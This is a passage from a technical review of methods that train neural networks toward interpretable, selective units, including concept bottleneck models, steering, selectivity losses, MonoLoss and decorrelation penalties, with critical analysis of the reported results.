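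The better evidence comes from pairs of smaller models with and without the module. Ismail and colleagues found that both kinds improved at nearly the same rate with more computation, and they call the difference a "fixed tax". The larger study that followed reached a similar conclusion, but its largest paired models used about 1/250 of the computation of Steerling-8B. Its estimates are also hard to interpret as a constant difference, because they imply that with unlimited computation the models with the module would have a lower loss than those without it. That probably reflects the difficulty of extrapolating from small models. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 that the best of these extrapolations predicted.

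#### Steering and suppression

To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at several layers. It tested 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality:

| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First phase, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
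| First phase, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Second phase, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the first phase, steering produced the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it considerably reduced output quality. For about a third of the concepts, the corresponding unit never became active, no matter how strong the steering was. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered such an intervention.

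The second phase therefore trained the model to respond to added concept vectors, rewarding it for activating the matching unit and for predicting words typical of the concept. In a shorter trial with and without this extra training, the concept rating rose only from 1.21 to 1.24, while quality rose from 0.99 to 1.14. The extra training thus mainly made steering less disruptive. Even then, the overall score only roughly matched that of a simple prompt in the first phase.

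Suppressing a concept by subtracting its contribution lowers the scores of words that fit the concept, but it also raises the scores of words whose vectors point the opposite way. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint" went up. Guide Labs solved this by subtracting only positive contributions, and it also pushes the hidden state away from the concept. Making the words less likely doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the concept, since it can produce fewer words about publishing and still use information about publishers.

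### Information beyond the label

The named unit may carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a unit for sports that also carries information about gender. Suppose the unit outputs 0.95 on passages about women's sport and 0.99 on passages about men's sport. The concept losses are 0.05 and 0.01, so the unit rates as an excellent detector of sport in both cases. But later layers can use the difference to tell the two apart, and someone who reads the activation as "sports" would not know. Cyan on the axis for red is a simpler case of the same problem.

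One test for leakage is to take only passages about sport and try to predict gender from the activation. These passages all have the same correct label, so the label can't help, and any success above chance is leakage. A second test is to round the activation to 0 or 1 and check whether the network's predictions get worse, which would show that it uses the extra information.

The usual remedy is to remove the incentive for leakage during training. In one of Koh and colleagues' versions, the second stage trains on the correct concept labels instead of the predicted concepts, so it never learns to use any other information in those units. Guide Labs does this for only part of training. It replaces the predicted named concepts with the correct ones every time at first, half the time by the end of the first phase, and never by the end of the second, so that training matches ordinary use. By the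 end of training, therefore, the prediction loss can again push extra information into the units.

The concept loss still counteracts this, and Guide Labs reports that it stayed at 0.002 through the second phase. A value this low suggests that the loss is averaged over all concepts, most of which are absent from any given passage, so it is less impressive than it looks. If a passage has 10 of 33,000 concepts and all are equally common, a predictor that ignored the text and used each concept's average frequency as its probability would score about 0.003.

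A unit may also respond to the wrong thing. Fraser and Wielopolski note that Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that the units of concept bottleneck models may not correspond to meaningful features of the input. For example, a unit could predict wing colour accurately by recognising the species from the beak. One can test this by changing only the wing in the picture and seeing whether the unit responds.

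### Second copies

A unit can be perfectly pure while the network also represents the concept elsewhere. In Steerling-8B, the obvious places are the unnamed concepts and the remainder, and the correlation penalty is meant to keep the named concepts out of both. The penalty catches exact copies. For example, if a concept is present at 1 percent of tokens, and a named and an unnamed unit both fire on exactly those tokens, their covariance is 0.0099.

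Covariance barely reveals when a concept is divided between units. If the named unit fires on half of the concept's occurrences and the unnamed unit fires on the other half, their covariance is −0.000025, close to the zero expected for unrelated units. Yet the named unit's exclusivity is only 50 percent, and suppressing it would leave half of the concept in place.

Guide Labs replies that linear independence is the right standard because token scores are a linear function of the parts. This argument is reasonable for attribution, which aims to avoid counting the same contribution twice, but it doesn't establish that only the named unit carries the concept.

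The reported values are also difficult to interpret. The penalty rose sharply in the last third of the first phase, which Guide Labs attributes partly to the growing use of predicted concepts. It then fell by 19 percent, from 1.91 to 1.55, in the second phase. But the penalty depends on the fourth power of the overall scale of k̂ and û, so shrinking both by 5 percent would have lowered it by about the same amount.

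A probe tests for second copies more directly. Ismail and colleagues trained probes to detect concepts from either the concept representation or what was left over, and the probes on the concept representation did better in models of every size. They report the gap between the two AUC values, but the value for the leftovers matters more for detecting second copies. AUC values of 0.95 and 0.85 would give a clear gap of 0.10, but the concept could still be detected from the leftovers, because 0.85 is far above the chance level of 0.5.

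Even a clean result at the module would leave the rest of the network untested. The module comes after all the transformer layers, which may already have used a concept to determine what the model writes next. The hidden state that reaches the module may then contain the result but not the concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accordingly limits its claim to particular questions about the output, rather than every unit or attention head.

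Anchoring inside the network could in principle act closer to where a concept originates, since the loss can act at every layer. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether an anchored concept in a transformer would stay in its assigned place or bypass that place through the connections that carry information between layers.

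## What happens when units are pushed to be selective without being given a concept?

A loss can push units to be selective while letting training determine which concept each unit represents. This removes the need to label examples of every concept. But the loss may reward something that only resembles selectivity, such as firing rarely or keeping activations close to 0 or 1.

### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

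In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether image networks need selective units at all. For *Selectivity considered harmful*, they added the class selectivity index to the training loss:

L = L_task − α · SI_mean

SI_mean averages the index over the units in each layer, then over the layers. It excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes. Training raises selectivity when α is positive and lowers it when α is negative. The experiments used one network on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and two on CIFAR-10, with 20 random seeds for each setting.

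Lowering selectivity did little harm to accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network lost no accuracy when its average selectivity index fell by a factor of about 2.5, and lost only about 2 percent when the index fell by a factor of about 20, almost to zero. The Tiny ImageNet network gained more than 2 percent. Raising selectivity significantly lowered accuracy in every network, even when the increase was small.

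Leavitt and Morcos tested whether training had only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. They looked for the weighted combinations with the highest possible selectivity, and found that training had suppressed selectivity in these too. They also compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations. Networks trained against selectivity differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, which wouldn't happen if training had only rotated the representation.

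This is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need class-selective units, but weaker evidence that ownership reduces accuracy, because a class is only one kind of concept. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network detects fur perfectly. It responds equally to cats, dogs, deer and horses and not to the other six classes, so its index is (1 − 0.33) / (1 + 0.33), or 0.5. Training for a higher index would make it respond to only one of the four animals, so it would detect fur less well.

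Like other unit-centric losses, this one also lets many units become selective for the same concept, although the classification loss works against that.

Leavitt and Morcos also had to estimate the index from each training batch, which can make an unselective unit look selective. Suppose a batch has one picture from each of 200 classes, and a unit outputs 1 for 20 random pictures and 0 for the rest. Its largest class mean is 1 and the others average about 0.095, so its index is 0.83 although it has no preference for any class. Training can therefore raise the index in a batch by making units fire rarely, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Forcing early layers to recognise whole classes can't be the only cause of the loss, because the results were similar when the term applied to only the first three or the last three layers.

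### Inhibiting monosemantic units in language models

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tried to improve language models by making their units less selective. They had compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that, in larger models, the kind of text that most activates a typical unit produces a response that stands out less. From this correlation they hypothesised that losing monosemantic units helps large models perform well.

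Their method gives each activation z a score:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z̄ is the unit's average activation and S² is its variance. During training, the method selects the activations with the top 2 percent of scores in two middle layers and adds a penalty, log (z − z̄)², that pulls them back towards the average.

The score measures how unusual an activation is, not how many concepts cause it. If a unit outputs 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest, its score when active is (1 − p)/p. A unit that detects one concept present at 1 percent of tokens scores 99, and so does a unit that fires on ten unrelated concepts, each present at 0.1 percent of tokens. A perfect detector of something present at half of all tokens scores only 1, so the penalty mainly affects units that fire rarely. Wang and colleagues found that units already known to detect something specific, such as a particular language,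 score higher than random units, but that doesn't show that most high-scoring units respond to one concept.

They trained three Pythia models with and without the penalty, for a tenth of the usual number of steps. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with inhibition, when the models saw no worked examples:

| Test | Guessing | 70 million | 410 million | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
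| SciQ (science questions) | 25 | 64.3 → 65.1 | 74.0 → 74.7 | 79.1 → 81.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 58.9 → 59.6 | 63.8 → 64.0 | 67.7 → 68.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | about 25 | 17.1 → 18.8 | 18.5 → 20.3 | 22.5 → 23.0 |
| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 38.8 → 38.1 | 45.5 → 44.2 | 52.2 → 50.4 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that inhibition helps with harder tasks because monosemantic units work like rote memory. ARC-Challenge is poor evidence for this, since every model scores below chance with or without inhibition. On ARC-Easy, where the models score above chance, inhibition made all three worse. The gains on SciQ are mostly smaller than the test's standard error, which is a little over one percentage point for 1,000 questions. Dropout, a standard technique that here randomly switched off a fifth of the activations during training, gave the 410-million-parameter model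 the same average gain in this setting as inhibition did.

At most, these results show that a language model can lose some of its rare, strong activations without much harm. Wang and colleagues didn't test a penalty with the opposite sign, so their work can't show whether more selectivity would have harmed the model. They mention a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues that found some benefits of monosemanticity.

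### Turning MonoScore into a loss

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues train for selectivity using MonoScore, the average similarity of the images that activate a unit. Their loss, MonoLoss, is

L_mono = 1 − average MonoScore of the active units

Training adds the score, computed on each batch, to the ordinary loss with a weight λ. The encoder that measures similarity is frozen, so training can improve the score only by changing which images activate a unit and how strongly.

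Suppose a unit responds equally to four images in a batch, three of bears and one of a football match. Any two bear images have a similarity of 0.8, and each bear image has a similarity of 0.2 to the match. Three of the six pairs are bear pairs, so the score is 0.5. The score rises to 0.8 if the unit stops responding to the match, but falls to 0.4 if it stops responding to one of the bears instead. The gradient therefore weakens the response to the match. But a unit that responds only to two of the three bears also scores 0.8, so the loss doesn't reward a unit for detecting every example of its concept.

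They first used MonoLoss to train sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features on the outputs of three image encoders. These are the results on ImageNet for one type, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features per batch:

| Image encoder | Reconstruction (R²) | MonoScore | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.846 → 0.840 | 0.437 → 0.602 | 0.144 → 0.462 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.846 → 0.848 | 0.466 → 0.583 | 0.233 → 0.326 |
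| Supervised vision transformer | 0.787 → 0.763 | 0.245 → 0.646 | 0.152 → 0.723 |

Class purity is the share of the images activating a feature that belong to the most common class among them. The increase in purity is more convincing than the increase in MonoScore, because training optimised MonoScore directly and never used the class labels. Purity rose in all 12 combinations of encoder and autoencoder, but it never exceeded 0.077 with plain ReLU autoencoders, so MonoLoss seems to need another mechanism to keep most features inactive.

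Like other single-unit scores, these averages don't show how many images of its class a feature misses or whether other features duplicate it. In a network that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned with MonoLoss, one unit fired on 73 images, while the unit of the same rank in the network trained without MonoLoss fired on 2,837.

With MonoLoss, the feature that mixed polar bears with sports and food responds mostly to bears, even at low activations. A few pictures like these are weak evidence because, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* points out, choosing examples by eye makes it easy to confirm what one already believes.

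#### Effects on classification

MonoLoss can also be applied to an ordinary classifier. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used it on the last layer of a pretrained network, the network overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They avoided this by adding a new linear layer before the classifier and using MonoLoss on that layer instead.

With the new layer, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 80.34 to 80.93 percent, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. This was at one of the four values of λ, and at the other three, accuracy was slightly lower than without MonoLoss. Across two networks, three datasets and four values of λ, accuracy rose in 17 of 24 cases, with changes ranging from −0.11 to +0.59 percentage points. These results are stronger evidence that MonoLoss does no noticeable harm than that it improves classification.

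Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Leavitt and Morcos, who found that raising selectivity did damage. Their term acted on layers throughout the network from the start of training, while MonoLoss acted on one new layer next to the output, where the network has to separate the classes anyway. MonoLoss also lets a unit respond to several classes if the encoder gives their images similar representations, as it might for the furry animals. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

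### Keeping only the strongest activations

Takahashi and colleagues build sparsity into the architecture instead of the loss. At chosen layers of their TopK language models, the network keeps the k largest entries of the hidden state and sets the rest to zero. The hidden state then works like the features of a sparse autoencoder, without needing a separate autoencoder. They report that the models largely keep the capabilities of ordinary language models.

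The gain in selectivity is limited too, since a unit in the sparse layers still has a token entropy equivalent to hundreds of equally weighted tokens. One reason is that the rule limits how many units are active on each token, but a single unit can still be active on any number of tokens. If a layer has 1,000 units and k is 100, the average unit is active on 10 percent of tokens. Even "the" makes up only about 5 percent of English text, so the average unit has to respond to several different tokens.

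### How a crispness penalty produces dead units

Oskin's *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (July 2026) has the most detailed experiments on language models. In his feed-forward layers, each unit combines two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Half of the units output A × B, which is high when both detectors are active. The other half output A × (1 − B), which is high when A is active and B is not. The attention value channels have the same form.

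Oskin wants each detector to give a clear yes or no, so he adds a crispness penalty, the sum of v(1 − v) over all detector values v. Each term is zero when v is 0 or 1 and highest when v is 0.5. When he applied the penalty to the feed-forward detectors, most of them became constants, and only 2 percent were still selective by his crisp-and-varying test.

A short calculation shows why the penalty allows this. Let μ be a detector's mean value. Its average penalty is

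E[v(1 − v)] = E[v] − E[v²]

The variance is E[v²] − μ², so E[v²] equals μ² + var. Substituting this gives

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − var

The penalty is the same for a perfect detector and a useless one that always outputs 0. If the perfect detector outputs 1 on 10 percent of tokens and 0 on the rest, μ(1 − μ) and the variance are both 0.09, so the penalty is zero. For the useless detector, both terms are zero, so the penalty is also zero.

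The variance has a minus sign in the penalty, so at a fixed mean the penalty falls as the variance rises. The equation therefore doesn't support Oskin's description of the penalty as a variance-minimiser. The variance disappears only because training can also lower the penalty by moving the mean to 0 or 1.

The penalty v(1 − v) has slope 1 − 2v, so minimizing it pushes every value below 0.5 towards 0 and every value above 0.5 towards 1. Suppose a detector outputs 0.4 on city names and 0.1 on everything else. The penalty pushes both values to 0, so the detector no longer distinguishes city names from anything else. The task loss can prevent this only if losing the detector would raise it enough to outweigh the penalty.

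A dead detector is also hard to revive, because its value comes from a sigmoid function, whose slope at a value v is v(1 − v). At a value of 0.01 the slope is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 0.5, so any gradient that reaches the weights is about 25 times weaker.

### Adding a floor on variance

Oskin's remedy is to penalise any detector whose variance is too low:

L_floor = λ · mean over detectors of max(0, 1 − var / 0.003)

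The penalty is at its maximum of 1 for a constant detector, 0.5 for a detector with a variance of 0.0015, and 0 for one with a variance of 0.003 or more. The term has to apply from the first training step because dead detectors recover slowly.

| | Crispness penalty only | With variance floor |
|---|---|---|
| Selective feed-forward detectors | 2% | 25% |
| Selective attention detectors | 20% | 45% |
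| Perplexity on held-out text | 23.2 | 20.1 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 240 | 144 |
| Accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test | 0.782 | 0.819 |

Without crispness pressure on the feed-forward detectors, the LAMBADA perplexity was 153, so the floor repaired the damage. Oskin also applied the floor to one type of layer at a time. Each version recovered most of the lost prediction quality but mainly revived detectors in the layers where the floor was applied. A model can therefore predict text well while many of its detectors are still dead.

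In a separate change, Oskin let each unit learn a mixture of its logical operation and GELU, a conventional activation function, and penalized the use of GELU. This raised the share of selective feed-forward detectors from 25 to 78 percent. No unit switched entirely to GELU, even without the penalty.

These percentages are less independent of the training loss than they look, because the loss pushes detectors above a floor that Oskin also uses as the threshold for counting them.

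The test treats a unit that perfectly detects a rare token as constant, so the floor penalises it too. If the token's frequency is 0.1 percent, the penalty is two thirds of that for a dead unit. Training can reduce the penalty by making the unit fire on other tokens as well. The floor therefore favours common concepts, as unit-centric losses do, but for a different reason.

### Making units less correlated

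Oskin then added a penalty on correlation, starting from the model with 78 percent selective detectors:

L_decorr = λ · average of R² over all pairs of detectors

R is the correlation between the values of two detectors across the tokens in a batch. It doesn't depend on scale, so the network can't reduce it by shrinking activations.

The penalty also discourages legitimate overlap between concepts. Suppose capitalised words make up 10 percent of a text, and a fifth of them are city names. Perfect detectors of the two concepts have a correlation of 0.43, which the loss penalises. Oskin argues that any building block that serves several purposes has this problem. A royalty detector is active in contexts about kings and about queens, so it correlates with the detectors of both.

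He trained models with five strengths of the penalty:

| Strength λ | Average correlation | Readers per concept | Inputs per unit | Selective detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 78.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.003 | 0.09 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 70.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 62.2% |

A concept's "readers" are the later units whose reading weights align with its direction. A unit's "inputs" are the tokens, earlier concepts and attention outputs that have to be added together to reconstruct what the unit responds to. Without the penalty, a few concepts have many readers, and most units need about two inputs. With the strongest penalty, hardly any concept has more than one reader, but each unit combines about 15 inputs.

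Even the weakest penalty removed most of the correlation and more than half of the readers. It also made units slightly simpler to describe, while stronger penalties made them more complicated. Someone who mainly wants readable units might therefore prefer a weak penalty, but Oskin concentrates on the strongest one because he wants units he can edit separately.

Prediction quality barely changed. With the strongest penalty, LAMBADA accuracy was 0.239, compared with 0.232 without the penalty, and perplexity on the same test fell from 143 to 133.

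### Does a concept move from 562 units to one?

Oskin says that editing a concept means changing a median of 562 units in the model without decorrelation, while the same concept occupies a single unit in the decorrelated model, which sounds like ownership. But when discussing how to concentrate a concept in fewer units, he writes that decorrelation "does the reverse, spreading each concept wider in exchange for editability".

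The two statements can both be true because he counts groups of units that fire together, such as the 562, and the penalty trains units not to fire together. The groups therefore shrink whether or not the concept becomes more concentrated. Suppose ten units all fire on every comparative adjective, forming one group of ten. After decorrelation, one might fire only on "bigger", another only on "longer", and so on. Each unit is now in its own group, but all ten are still needed to cover the concept "comparative adjective", and each has only a tenth of the total response.

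Oskin's own example looks similar. When the decorrelated model continues "The cat is much bigger" with "than", the main contributors include a unit that fires on "longer" and "more", another that fires on "more", "less" and "weaker", and an attention head that reads "bigger". The comparative has no unit of its own, and two units respond to "more". "One unit" therefore means a place you can edit without also having to edit copies that fire at the same time, though the rest of the network may still contain the concept.

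The figure of 562 may also overstate the original number of copies. In the model without decorrelation, a single shared pattern accounts for 74 to 90 percent of the variance among the A × B units of each layer. In the deep layers this pattern has almost no effect on predictions, and Oskin describes it as loud but meaningless. Units that share it would count as firing together even if they had different functions.

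#### What the edits measure

Oskin tests how easily units can be edited by adding a token's vector to a unit's writing weights, so that the model predicts that token more strongly whenever the unit fires. Oskin measures the side effects as the change in predictions at positions where the unit doesn't fire. In the decorrelated model, they are small and stay small as the edit gets stronger. Editing a whole group in the other model has larger side effects, which grow with the strength of the edit.

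However, one can also edit a single unit in the model trained without decorrelation. Its crispest units have a median side effect of about 0.00005, roughly a tenth of the typical value in the decorrelated model (about 0.0005). The advantage of decorrelation is consistency, because it removes the units that cause large side effects. These edits only attach a new output to a unit, so they don't test whether changing one unit changes or removes a concept everywhere.

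Ablation would be a better test. In the model without decorrelation, removing any single A × B unit had almost no effect on the loss, while removing all of them raised it by 0.65. Repeating this on the decorrelated model would show whether removing a single unit now affects the loss more. Retraining a probe after removing the unit that supposedly owns a concept would show whether other units still carry that concept.

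Oskin's other measurements suggest that such a loss is least necessary for simple token properties. In a deep layer of the model without decorrelation, the best single unit detected newlines with an AUC of 1.00 and digits with 0.97, slightly better than a weighted combination of all A × B units. For capitalised words, the best unit reached 0.75 and the combination 0.82. Other units may still hold copies of these properties, but the results show that the properties don't have to be spread across units. More abstract patterns, such as clause boundaries, were spread over 15 to 40 units, and no single unit reproduced them.

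#### What the flat perplexity leaves open

All of these models have 125 million parameters, and each result comes from one random seed. The two legible models scored 0.232 and 0.239 on LAMBADA, a difference much smaller than the spread among the five converged baseline runs in Oskin's September 2026 paper, which scored between 0.248 and 0.274. Both legible models fall below that range. The two sets of experiments may not be exactly comparable, but the lower scores are a reason to doubt that the legible design preserves performance, even if adding decorrelation doesn't reduce it further.

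The tests also use text similar to the training data. Sharing a concept between many readers may help a network combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, the benefit that Hinton and colleagues attributed to distributed representations. Decorrelation removes most of this sharing, so any damage might appear only on new combinations. Oskin names this as the next thing to measure. He also expects decorrelation to hurt performance when parameters are scarcer, because each unit has to rebuild what it could have shared.

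### Counting the contributors to a prediction

Oskin also claims in his July paper that one can explain these models' predictions with far fewer components. For the prediction "than", he counts about 1,200 effective contributors in a conventional model, about 31 in the legible model and about 15 after decorrelation. He gives no formula for "effective" and notes that other predictions in the decorrelated model still involve hundreds of components.

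His September paper, *Through the Looking Glass*, shows how much such counts depend on the treatment of negative contributions. Suppose ten components each add 1 to a token's score, 1,000 others each add 0.01, and another 1,000 each subtract 0.01. The small contributions cancel, leaving a net score of 10. The number of components needed to reach 90 percent then depends on the total:

| Total | Amount | Components needed in the example | Median in Oskin's conventional model |
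|---|---|---|---|
| Net, with signs | 10 | 9 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 20 | 810 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 30 | 1,710 | 23,971 |

The last column covers 115 confident predictions by the conventional model. Ignoring signs makes the count about 450 times as large, because most of the additional components cancel each other.

This weakens the July comparison but doesn't refute it. If the figure of 1,200 ignores signs, much of it may be contributions that cancel, and the true gap between the models could be far smaller than a factor of 80. But 53 and 15 aren't directly comparable, since they come from different formulas and different predictions. The legible models can have cancellation too, because their writing weights can be negative even though their detectors can't. A fair comparison would apply the signed count to both kinds of model on the same predictions.

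Oskin's September results also show that conventional models already allow short explanations. For the median prediction, he found eight components that were enough to produce the same token when he set every other feed-forward unit and attention channel at that position to zero. Eight randomly chosen components never produced it. The search relies on knowing the model's answer, and the model still processes the rest of the text normally, so these eight components aren't the whole computation. Several different sets can often produce the same prediction. Despite these limits, the results show that a short list of contributors is not by itself evidence that an ownership loss, or any other pressure towards selectivity, has changed how a model represents its concepts.
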